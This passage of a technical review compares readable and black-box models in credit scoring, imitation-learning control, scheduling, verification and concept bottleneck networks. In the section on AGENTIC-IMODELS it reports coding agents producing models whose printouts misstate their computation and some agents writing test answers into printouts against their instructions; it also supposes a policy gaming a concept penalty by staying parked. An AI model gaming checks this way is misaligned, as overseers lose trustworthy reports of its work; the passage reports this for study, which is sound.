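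The methods could barely be ranked on classification. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods overlapped. The researchers also tried to predict the methods' average performance on a dataset from properties such as its size and how close it is to linear. This explained 64% of the variation between regression datasets and 28% between classification datasets. They suggest that classification results depend on where each model draws the line between overlapping groups, which varies from one dataset to the next. Most scores in banks and courts are classifications, so a developer there has to try several kinds of model, but probably won't lose much accuracy by picking the one that people find easiest to read.

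They also tested the models on changed data. In regression, they withheld a quarter of the range of outcomes from training and then tested on it, which is like training on cheap and mid-priced houses and predicting the prices of expensive ones. EBMs, symbolic regression and the neural additive models still ranked highest, while trees and the models with squares and products dropped in rank. Trees are poorly suited to this test because each of their predictions is an average of training outcomes. In classification, they changed the share of "yes" cases by up to a factor of two and again found no clear ranking. Neither test covers a change in how the columns relate to the outcome, such as a recession in which well-paid people start to default.

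The optimised tree method took a hundred times as long to train, and it produced much smaller trees than ordinary tree-building, though they scored slightly lower. A bank spends the extra time when it trains the model, not at each decision, so it matters mainly to those who retrain often. Symbolic regression compared less well with other methods on large datasets, even when the researchers gave it more time. Its formulas stayed short however much data there was, and the researchers suspect that its preference for short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.

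The study includes no black-box model. It can show which readable form does best but not what readability costs.

### What a black box adds

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared three black boxes (XGBoost, a random forest and a neural network) with logistic regression (a linear model for classification) and decision trees on seven datasets. The table shows the difference between the two groups' best F1 scores, with F1 averaged over the possible outcomes.

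| Task | Best black box | Best of logistic regression and tree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (1,000 loans) | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| Income of adults in a census | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| Ratings of cars | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Phases of hand gestures | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

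The gap is large for gestures and small for credit, where some of the paper's scores vary by more than 0.015 between test sets. This is close to what Rudin predicts, since a loan application is much more like structured data with meaningful columns than a stream of hand positions is. The forest result may understate the gap for a readable model, because a tree that fits half a million plots of land could be far too big to read. But the comparison has no additive model, which might have closed part of the gap.

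*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.917 for black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who defaults than to a random person who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. In 1,000 such pairs, the black boxes put 83 in the wrong order and the additive model 100.

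A bank, however, sets a cut-off and refuses everyone who scores above it, rather than choosing between pairs of people. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants will default, and its cut-off wrongly refuses a tenth of the good payers. If the scores of both groups form bell curves of equal width, the bank also refuses about 750 of the defaulters with an AUC of 0.917, about 700 with 0.900, and about 655 with 0.883. At a loss of $5,000 per default, choosing the additive model over the black box costs some $250,000. A difference of 0.017 in AUC can therefore matter to a large lender, just as the estimated 7.5% of profit might matter to Zhang's retailer. Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, and two models with the same AUC can perform differently at the one cut-off the bank uses.

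The 0.917 is an average over four families of black-box model, so using the best one for each dataset would probably widen the gap. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between variables. This is plausible, but they tested only one kind of additive model, and a better one might have scored above 0.900. Their data also differ considerably from lending or sentencing data. The datasets include medical records, but also wine, spam and speech sounds. The researchers dropped the credit dataset because most of its columns were yes-or-no, which made it useless for comparing the explanation methods they were studying.

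### Why different models tie, and when they don't

Rudin's argument relies on the Rashomon set, meaning all the models whose error is within some small margin of the best model's.

Noise in the outcomes enlarges the set of models with nearly equal accuracy. Suppose a tenth of a bank's applicants each have a 52% chance of default, and two models differ only in their predictions for this group. The model that predicts default for all of them will be right about 52% of them, and the model that predicts repayment will be right about 48%. Across all applicants, the models' accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points. In a test on 1,000 people, chance alone would move that difference by about one point, so the test could not reliably show which model was better. If those applicants had a 98% chance of default, the difference would be 9.6 points, which the test could easily detect.

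Rudin's argument also weakens as the amount of data grows. With a million test cases, the difference varies by about 0.03 points by chance, so the bank can detect a 0.4-point advantage and earn money from it.

A large Rashomon set may also contain no readable model of the type the developer has chosen. For example, an outcome might be "yes" whenever an odd number of 20 conditions hold. A person can state this rule in a sentence, but a decision tree has to check all 20 conditions and has about a million endpoints. Adding noise to the outcome creates more ties between models without making the tree any shorter. Similarly, the car ratings in the table came from a small hierarchy of rules written by experts, so an exact readable model exists, but logistic regression scored only 0.358.

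### Whether simple scores are less fair

Two equally accurate models can still treat groups differently. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argue that simplifying a score makes it less accurate and less fair. They prove that for any rule that sorts applicants into broad categories and ranks each category by its average, some more complex rule is both more accurate and fairer.

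For example, a hypothetical bank has 200 applicants and money for 100 loans. Within each row of the table, minority applicants repay as often as other applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Share who repay | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Short history, always paid rent on time | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| Short history, other | 60 | 40% | 36 |

Applicants with a short credit history repay 60% of the time on average, so if the bank looks only at credit history, it lends to the 100 applicants with a long one, and 80 repay. It turns away four minority applicants who are among the safest. If it lent to those four instead of four random applicants with long histories, it could expect 80.4 repayments, and about 23 borrowers would come from the minority instead of 20.

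Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result is more troubling, because it shows that a simple rule can create a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with a short history, 45% of minority applicants repay, compared with 70% of the others. A bank that doesn't ask about rent can therefore improve its predictions by asking about ethnicity, which will count against minority applicants. If the bank knows who paid their rent, asking about ethnicity doesn't improve its predictions any further.

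This is a good argument against rules that are too coarse, but a weaker one for black boxes, because a rule with a second question, about rent, is still readable. The theorem shows only that some more complex rule is better on both measures, and the bank may not be allowed to use that rule or may not find it. Favouring the four minority renters means taking ethnicity into account, which American lending law forbids. If the bank instead asks everyone about rent and lends to the safest, 84 people repay but only about 16 borrowers come from the minority. A black box that maximises accuracy would give the same result. The theorem also assumes that the bank knows the true repayment rate of every category, but a real bank has to estimate it, from fewer people each time it splits a category.

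A readable rule at least lets a critic see that the bank ignores rent, but she still needs the table to know whom this hurts.

### When the printed rule isn't the one that runs

All of this assumes that the rule people read is the rule that makes the decision. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* how easily the two can differ. They had coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, invent new regression models. The agents tried to improve both the models' accuracy on 65 datasets and how well another language model could answer questions about a fitted model from its printed description alone.

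One of the best results, HingeEBM, works in two stages. It fits a sum of bent lines, and if enough of the variation is left over, it trains an EBM to correct the errors. The printout leaves out the correction and also straightens the bent lines. In a demonstration, the true outcome rose by 1.5 for each unit of the third column above zero and by only 0.3 below it. The model printed

y = 1.9688·x0 + 0.5194·x1 + 1.5351·x2 − 0.1190

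With the first two columns at zero and the third column at 2, the equation gives 2.95 and the true value is 3.0. With the third column at −2, it gives −3.19 and the true value is −0.6. Singh and colleagues report that the hidden EBM captures the bend, so the actual prediction should be near the truth, and a reader who trusts the equation would be off by about 2.6. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", an ordinary linear method that HingeEBM doesn't use.

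Of the ten models that the paper highlights, at least four print something different from what they compute. One of these prints a short formula, but uses a blend of black boxes to make predictions for batches of cases. Other models print the whole calculation, such as a tree with four endings. SmartAdditive is somewhere in between. It prints a curve as a straight line if the line accounts for more than 90% of the curve's variation, and otherwise prints a table.

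The readability tests probably missed this because they used small artificial datasets, many of them simple enough for the printed equation to be nearly right. They also graded some answers against the function that generated the data rather than the fitted model. Some agents cheated more openly by writing the answers to test questions into the printouts, which their instructions forbade. The researchers caught this with 157 questions the agents had never seen. New questions of the same type might not reveal a hidden correction, but comparing the outputs of the printed equation and the program on many real cases would.

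Leaving the hidden stage out of the printed coefficients can matter for the people being scored. On a set of mortgage records, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped agents notice that gender had a small effect. If the hidden stage also used gender, the coefficients would not show it.

Elhadri and colleagues call their model, XNNTAB, fully interpretable, but it has a milder version of the problem. It nearly matches an ordinary neural network on all seven datasets. It predicts from features learned inside a network, and a separate program then looks for a rule to describe each feature. On the census data, one rule is "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week", but it covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate that feature. Some features get no rule and still affect the prediction. A credit decision involves 19 active features on average. XNNTAB's scores are therefore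 poor evidence that an inspectable model can match a black box.

Even a completely accurate explanation can hide most of the model. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, designed a method for lenders who must explain each refusal but don't want competitors to copy their model. If the secret rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender may tell a young applicant that it refused her because her income is below $5,000 and she is 20 or younger. Zhong and colleagues count this as faithful because the lender does refuse everyone who fits that description. The method picks the extra conditions so that each explanation covers as few people as possible. But the applicant could easily conclude that her age was part of the reason, and if she reapplied at 21 with the same income, the lender would refuse her again.

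## Control and scheduling policies written as short programs

The actions of a policy that steers a car determine which situations it meets next, whereas a mistake in one applicant's credit score does not change the next applicant's file. If the car drifts to the edge of the road, the policy has to steer from there, perhaps without ever having learned how. Restricting such a policy to a short program can therefore worsen its driving far more than its error rate on single decisions suggests.

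Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the worst case for a policy that imitates an expert and picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T unrelated decisions, the policy makes Tε mistakes on average. Over a sequence of T steps, the average can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake may lead to situations that never came up in training. With ε = 0.1% and T = 200, the policy makes an average of 0.2 mistakes if the decisions are unrelated, and about 19 if the first mistake makes every later step wrong too. More data can push ε towards zero for a flexible network, but a tree too small to express what the expert does will keep some error however much data there is.

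Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, trains the policy on the situations that its own actions lead to. The policy acts, the expert marks what it would have done at each step, and DAgger adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. The extra cost is then at most roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the policy's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When driving, u is small on a wide road, where the expert can steer back, but about T beside a cliff, where the guarantee is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no imitation method can avoid the T² growth, even if it can question the expert at will.

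### VIPER and the size of its trees

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses a trained neural network as the expert, and it also uses the network's estimates of future reward to weight each situation s:

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward from situation s onwards if the network plays as usual. Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then plays as usual. In the video game Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is far away, because the choice of move hardly affects the total, and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER samples situations in proportion to their weights and uses CART to grow a tree on the sample. The new tree then plays, which produces more situations to sample. VIPER repeats this for a number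 of rounds and keeps the best tree.

The weights matter because a small tree can't copy all of the expert's decisions. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a corridor with a prize down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. Always going left agrees with the expert almost everywhere but misses the side passage and earns nothing, while always going right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full prize. Zhang's method for simplifying a coupon policy also weighted each disagreement by the profit at stake. Bastani and colleagues prove a better guarantee for the weighted version of DAgger, but the proof doesn't extend to trees, for which VIPER relies on a rule of thumb.

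| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200 | 200 | 3 | 1 |
| Toy Pong, played against a wall | 250 | 250 | 31 | 15 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | 384 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | 4,878 |

The first three rows show no loss of capability, but 200, 250 and 21 are the highest possible scores, so these tests couldn't reveal any advantage the network might have. The half-cheetah task has no maximum score, and there the tree scores 4% lower than the network.

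Anyone can read the tree with one question, but the Atari tree is harder. The trees that Bastani and colleagues grew for this game were at most 16 questions deep, so a person can trace any single move, but a tree with 385 endings fails Lipton's test of readability. A tree of 127 nodes, about a sixth of the size, scores 20, one point less than the larger tree. A tree of 31 nodes only ties with its opponent. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. The tree also needs a separate step to turn the screen images into positions and speeds, and reading the tree would not reveal a fault in that step.

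Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees mainly because software can check them, even when they are far too large for a person to read.

### Do programs cope better with unfamiliar situations?

Several research groups have reported that policies written as programs do better than neural networks in situations unlike their training. If so, this advantage would offset some of the drawbacks of the restriction. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited these experiments in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that the programs and networks differed in other ways besides their form.

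One experiment used the racing simulator TORCS. Verma and colleagues had trained programs and networks on one track and tested them on others. In one such program, the car aims for a slightly higher engine speed when it is almost exactly in the middle of the track and a slightly lower one otherwise. The networks drove faster on the training tracks and crashed on all the new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they were slow. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed along the track:

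| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The lap times for the cautious networks leave out many failures. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap of G-Track-1, and 76% and 69% of those managed the two new tracks. On Aalborg, 4 of 15 learned the track, and all four managed the other two. But a developer can discard a network that fails on its own training track, and the result still supports the suspicion about speed. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs would crash too, if the search had found any. On the training tracks, the program's laps took 13% and 45% longer than those of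 the original networks, so the restriction did reduce capability.

In Karel, a robot performs tasks on a grid. The programs could sense only the cells next to the robot, while one of the networks received the whole grid. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12, that network scored 0.00 on four of the five tasks at 100 × 100 and 0.01 on the other. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the programs' narrow view plus the robot's last action, which the network needs to tell whether the robot is going up or down a staircase. This network scored a perfect 1.00 on four tasks at 100 × 100. The programs scored 1.00 on two of those tasks, and 0.21 and 0.45 on the other two. No method worked on the fifth task, harvesting. The narrow view wasn't enough by itself, since an earlier network with the same view and a more complicated form of memory had mostly failed. But a robot that sees only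 nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

The last comparison, leaving a tight parking space, gave a mixed result. Programs solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the test cases, which had tighter spaces. Networks fell from 86% to 18%. The networks were therefore slightly better on average in the test cases, but the programs were more reliable, in that two of the 30 solved every test case and none of the 15 networks did.

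Programs may still have an advantage where a task needs an explicit data structure, such as a queue of places to visit. In a sparse maze, a program written by a language model reached the goal every time, while a network with memory reached it about 10% of the time. But the program's search method assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, so the result is more a demonstration than a fair comparison. In the racing and grid experiments, the apparent benefit of programs came largely from caution and a short list of inputs. A developer can give a network both, though the network would still be a black box.

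### A program that schedules a factory

In a job shop, each job consists of operations that must run in a set order on particular machines, and each machine handles one operation at a time. The scheduler wants the last job to finish as early as possible. Factories often use dispatching rules, such as "take the job with the shortest next operation". Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present ProRL, which learns a program that switches between five such rules as conditions in the shop change. They print this one:

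- If 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST is above 0, take the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST is above 0, take the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, take the job with the shortest next operation.

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure unevenness as (largest − smallest) / largest. LD applies this formula to the machines' loads, JD to the work remaining in each job, and ST to the lengths of the unscheduled operations.

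With the smaller terms left out, the program works roughly as follows. If the operations are similar in length, it takes the job with the most work left. If their lengths vary a lot, many machines are free and the jobs have similar amounts of work left, it takes the job with the fewest operations left. Otherwise it takes the shortest next operation. Suppose five of ten machines are free, with LD = 0.5, AO = 0.1, JD = 0.4 and ST = 0.9. The sums are −0.90 and 0.26, so the program takes the job with the fewest operations left. If only two machines are free, the second sum falls to −0.24 and the program takes the shortest next operation. If five are free but ST is 0.3, the first sum is 0.21 and the program takes the job with the most work left.

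The program is quite readable, but it is easy to misread. The paper calls LD, JD and ST measures of "balance", although they are zero when everything is perfectly balanced. Uneven machine loads make the most-work rule more likely, but when Hu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4.1 to explain the program, its summary had the rule applying when "resources are balanced". The formula for LD, as printed, also counts only the shortest operation on each machine as that machine's load. The size of a weight can mislead too. ChatGPT called AO's weight of +1.20 a strong influence, but if AO is a share of all operations, the term never adds more than 0.12 with ten operations per job, because each job can have only one operation ready at a time.

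To find a program, ProRL makes random changes to its structure, tunes the weights of each version on trial schedules and keeps the best. It doesn't need a neural network to learn from. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known schedules, for four of the sixteen groups of problems in two standard collections. The "best single rule" is whichever rule turned out best on each problem. CP-SAT is a conventional solver, given an hour per problem.

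| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing among the rules | Program | Best neural scheduler | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

The program easily beats the hand-written rules it is made of. It also beats a network given the same five inputs, five rules and 10,000 trial schedules per problem, and it was already ahead after only 100 trials (about 50 seconds of training). Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete and so gives the network's training method little feedback. If they are right, the result is more about training methods than about programs. Running ProRL's kind of search on the weights of a small network would help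 test this explanation.

The neural schedulers in the fifth column build or improve schedules directly instead of choosing among rules. The best of them beat the program in 13 of the 16 groups, usually by less than three percentage points. But this comparison favours the program, because ProRL tuned a separate program to each problem, whereas such neural schedulers can learn in advance and then handle new problems. A factory using ProRL in this way would get a new program with each new set of orders, so its policy would keep the same form but wouldn't stay fixed.

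### What a proof about a program covers

Testing checks some situations, while verification tries to prove a statement about all of them. In toy Pong, VIPER's tree had a perfect score over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then gave the tree and the game's rules to a solver, which found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They added one question at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't lose in that case, but they had no way of knowing whether it lost in others.

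Such proofs are easier for trees because a tree divides all situations into blocks and assigns one action to each. Suppose a cart starts anywhere between −2 and 2 on a track, and the policy moves it one unit left if its position is above 0 and one unit right otherwise. In both cases, the cart is between −1 and 1 after one step. Repeating the calculation from that range shows that the cart never leaves it, so two short calculations cover infinitely many starting points and any number of steps.

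With a real pole on a cart, the blocks change shape as they move, so the software has to enclose them in slightly larger ones. As König, Marton and colleagues (2026) point out in *VESPA*, a "safe" verdict is still a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. They could not prove that any of the pole-balancing trees with nearly perfect average scores were safe for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof reached only step 27. Some of these trees may be safe, but a high average score isn't enough to show it.

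The method traces each apparent failure back to the situations it came from and starts half of the further training there. This raised the average number of steps covered by a proof from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On an easier task, getting a car out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs turned an unsafe tree into one that provably reaches the goal. (The runs aren't independent, since they count a pruned and an unpruned version of each tree separately.) This is real progress on the 2018 proof for the pole, which covered ten steps and simplified the physics.

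A proof also covers only the property being checked. Bastani and colleagues had a tree that never dropped the pole, but when they tried to prove that it would bring the pole to rest upright, they found that it wouldn't. For Atari Pong they had no model of the game, so they could check only how far the inputs can shift before the tree changes its move. The check took under three seconds per situation, compared with 12 seconds to more than an hour for a network, but it doesn't establish that the move is a good one. Two other problems remain even when the policy is readable. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can pass such checks at every step and still fail through small errors that build up. They also note that most methods assume a known or accurately approximated environment.

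Even complete information about a policy and its surroundings may not make it practical to check whether the policy is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that deciding whether a single fixed agent is safe can be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of such a problem. The result concerns the worst case, and a small tree over a few hundred steps may be much easier to check.

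The "Policy Verification" part of the ProRL appendix contains only a two-dimensional plot of 20,000 situations sampled by Hu and colleagues, in which the three dispatching rules form separate clusters. The plot proves nothing about the schedules. A reader can see from the printed program that it never uses the other two rules, and a solver could work out exactly which combinations of the five inputs lead to each choice. Neither would give an upper limit on how late the last job finishes, because that depends on how the inputs change as the jobs move through the shop.

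## Networks forced to decide through named concepts

VIPER's tree could play Atari Pong only because a separate step first turned the screen into positions and speeds. Programmers can write that step for a ball and two paddles, but not for finding a hooked beak or a suspicious mole in any photograph, so a neural network has to do it. In a concept bottleneck model, the network must output a short list of named concepts, and a simple rule decides from that list alone. Koh and colleagues named the design in 2020, though similar models date from 2009.

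### From a photograph to a decision

Suppose a skin clinic uses a network to estimate, from a photograph of a mole, the probability that each of three concepts is present. The clinic multiplies each probability by a fixed number of points and refers the patient to a specialist if the total is above 3.

| Concept | Network's estimate | Points | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Irregular border | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
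| Several colours | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

This patient's total is 3.2, so the clinic refers her. If a nurse looks at the mole and finds that its border is smooth, she can change the 0.9 to 0. The total falls to 1.4 and the referral disappears. The nurse doesn't need to know how to diagnose melanoma. She supplies one fact that she can see, and the rule works out what follows from it. (A language model that answers fixed questions about a document can play the network's part in the same design.)

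The rule is readable, but the network is still a black box, so the system as a whole isn't inspectable. The design is only meant to ensure that the network can influence the decision through the three concepts and in no other way.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested how much it helps to correct the concepts a model predicts. Their models had to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types that differ in body parts such as heads and feet. A black-box network was right 88% of the time. The concept bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time on its own and 92.0% after perfect corrections. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised its accuracy to 88.6% when allowed to correct one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when allowed to correct them all, because the expert also introduced errors. A language model that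 was about as accurate as the expert overall was much less useful. It was right only half the time about whether the robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often.

On another task, a concept bottleneck model did better than a black-box network, though its extra labels and training may explain this more than the restriction does. The models checked images of completed Sudoku boards, deciding only when they could be right 99% of the time and leaving the rest to a person. The concepts were the 27 conditions for a valid board, one for each row, column and block. The concept bottleneck model decided 80% of the boards and the black-box network decided 3%. However, the concept model learned from 27 labels per board and the network from one. The concept detectors could also train for up to 100 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the network.

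### How one number carries two messages

Suppose 100 photographs show moles that all have streaks, and half of the moles are melanomas. The true value of the concept "streaks" is "yes" for every mole, so a rule that uses only this value must classify them all the same way and will get 50 right.

Now suppose the melanomas also have a bluish haze, which isn't on the clinic's list. The network notices it, and estimates the probability of streaks as 0.62 for the melanomas and 0.60 for the harmless moles. The rule is

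score = 100 × streaks − 61, with a diagnosis of melanoma if the score is positive

The melanomas score +1 and the harmless moles −1, so the system gets all 100 right. A doctor who reads the rule sees a cut-off for streaks. If she reads the estimates, she sees that every mole probably has streaks, which is true. She can't tell from either one that the haze decides the diagnosis.

She can discover this by accident if she corrects the concept estimates. When she changes them all to 1.00, the right value for every mole, every score rises to 39. The system then diagnoses 50 harmless moles as melanomas, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

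### Why accurate concepts don't prevent leakage

Developers often train the network and the rule together, by minimising

λ × concept loss + label loss

Each loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the true answer), and λ is the weight on the concept loss. If the network estimated 0.61 for all 100 moles, the concept loss would be 0.4943. The scores would all be zero, which as log-odds means a 50% chance of melanoma, so the label loss would be 0.6931. Spreading the estimates to 0.62 and 0.60 raises the concept loss by about 0.0001, to 0.4944, and lowers the label loss by 0.38, to 0.3133. This reduces the total loss unless λ is above about 2,800. All the concepts are correct either way by the usual test, which counts an estimate above 0.5 as "yes".

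Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It encourages each concept's representation to contain everything about that concept, but has no term that penalises other information. In the worst case, they point out, a single concept's representation could encode the whole image.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show that accuracy reveals little about how a model uses its concepts. They trained two models on images of coloured shapes, the first with λ = 0.1 and the second with λ = 0.01. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and on labels. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below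 what a rule trained on the true concepts could reach.

A larger λ reduced leakage in their experiments but never eliminated it, and too large a λ made training fail. On a simple task with three concepts, only three of five training runs reached 90% accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50.

Developers can put the same layer inside a policy trained with reinforcement learning, such as one that steers a car. The reward replaces the label, and λ again sets how heavily concept errors are penalised. Someone also has to label the concepts in the situations that the policy itself reaches, much as the expert does in DAgger. A heavy concept penalty could do more damage here, because the policy influences which situations it has to describe. If the penalty is part of the reward, the policy can score well by keeping the car parked and correctly identifying the concepts in the same empty street at every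 step.

### Two measures, and what they miss

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. I(a, b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y to begin with. For a concept with true value c and predicted value ĉ, concept-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

In the mole example, H(y) is one bit. The true value contains no information about the label and the estimate contains the full bit, so CTL = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible score.

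Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉ₁, ĉ₂) / √(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) − I(c₁, c₂) / √(H(c₁)H(c₂)))

A network might, for instance, raise its estimate for streaks whenever the border is irregular. The rule can then still detect the irregularity if the network misjudges the border. But when a nurse corrects the border, the estimate for streaks still contains the old information about it. Parisini and colleagues average CTL over all concepts and ICL over all pairs of concepts.

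Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs on the robot task. Their list of concepts was incomplete, and 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that no concept described. The leakage scores come from one training run and the accuracies from ten.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% |
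| Probabilistic model (a distribution for each concept) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% |

The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage, but it predicts the label directly from the image until somebody corrects a concept. The clinic could do the same by having a second network diagnose each mole from its image and printing the list of concepts next to the diagnosis. The concept estimates might then contain only information about streaks, borders and colours, and CTL would be zero, even though the estimates had no effect on the diagnosis.

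The score can also be too pessimistic, because CTL measures what information the concepts contain, while an overseer needs to know what information the decision uses. The standard model has a CTL of 0.0523, but when the researchers replaced its estimates with its own yes-or-no answers, its accuracy on the affected robots didn't change, so its rule apparently didn't use the extra information. Its concept detectors were also trained without the labels. The leakage probably came from visual similarity, since an unfamiliar pointed foot looks a little like the pointed feet on the list, and pointed feet help to identify the type.

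Concept embedding models represent each concept by many numbers. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger training on the concepts moved leaked information out of the predicted probabilities and into these longer representations, which the label predictor uses. A leakage score based on the probabilities would miss it.

Feeding a model its own rounded answers about the concepts is a more direct test. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this on robot models whose concepts were written by a language model and labelled by an image model. In a bottleneck built this way, rounding lowered performance on the affected robots by 7.8 percentage points, exactly as much as supplying the true answers did. They conclude that the model relied on leakage. This is probably right, but their method rounds each answer to a very high or very low score, so some of the loss may come from the extreme inputs or from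 discarding real uncertainty about a concept.

On photographs of 25 bird species, a model with machine-labelled concepts was more accurate before correction than one with human-labelled concepts. Correcting every concept lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the other model's from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single run.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the rule, and to train the rule separately on the true concepts. Both 0.62 and 0.60 then become "yes", so the difference between them can no longer convey information about the haze. Parisini and colleagues regard such models as free of leakage by construction. The yes-or-no answers could still reveal something about the label if the network made more mistakes on melanomas than on other moles, but a rule trained on true concepts never learns to use those mistakes.

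How much accuracy this costs depends on the list. Parisini and colleagues trained classifiers on the true values of the concepts, first with the full list and then with some concepts removed:

| Task | Concepts kept | Accuracy, full list | Accuracy, shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 2 of 3 | 100% | 79% |
| Simple flat shapes | 3 of 5 | 100% | 75% |
| Coloured solid shapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 66% |
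| Bird species | 22 of 112 | 100% | 84% |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84% |

The restriction lowers performance only when the network gets concepts wrong, provided the list of concepts is complete. If the list is shorter, a system that truly decides by the concepts alone can do little better than the figures in the last column, however good the network is.

A simpler rule can also reduce accuracy. A rule that only adds up points can't represent every combination of concepts. On three tasks altered to require combinations it can't represent, its accuracy was between 69% and 86%, even when it was given the true concepts. When the researchers trained networks together with these overly simple rules, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, because restricting the readable part of the system moved some of the decision into the part that nobody can read.

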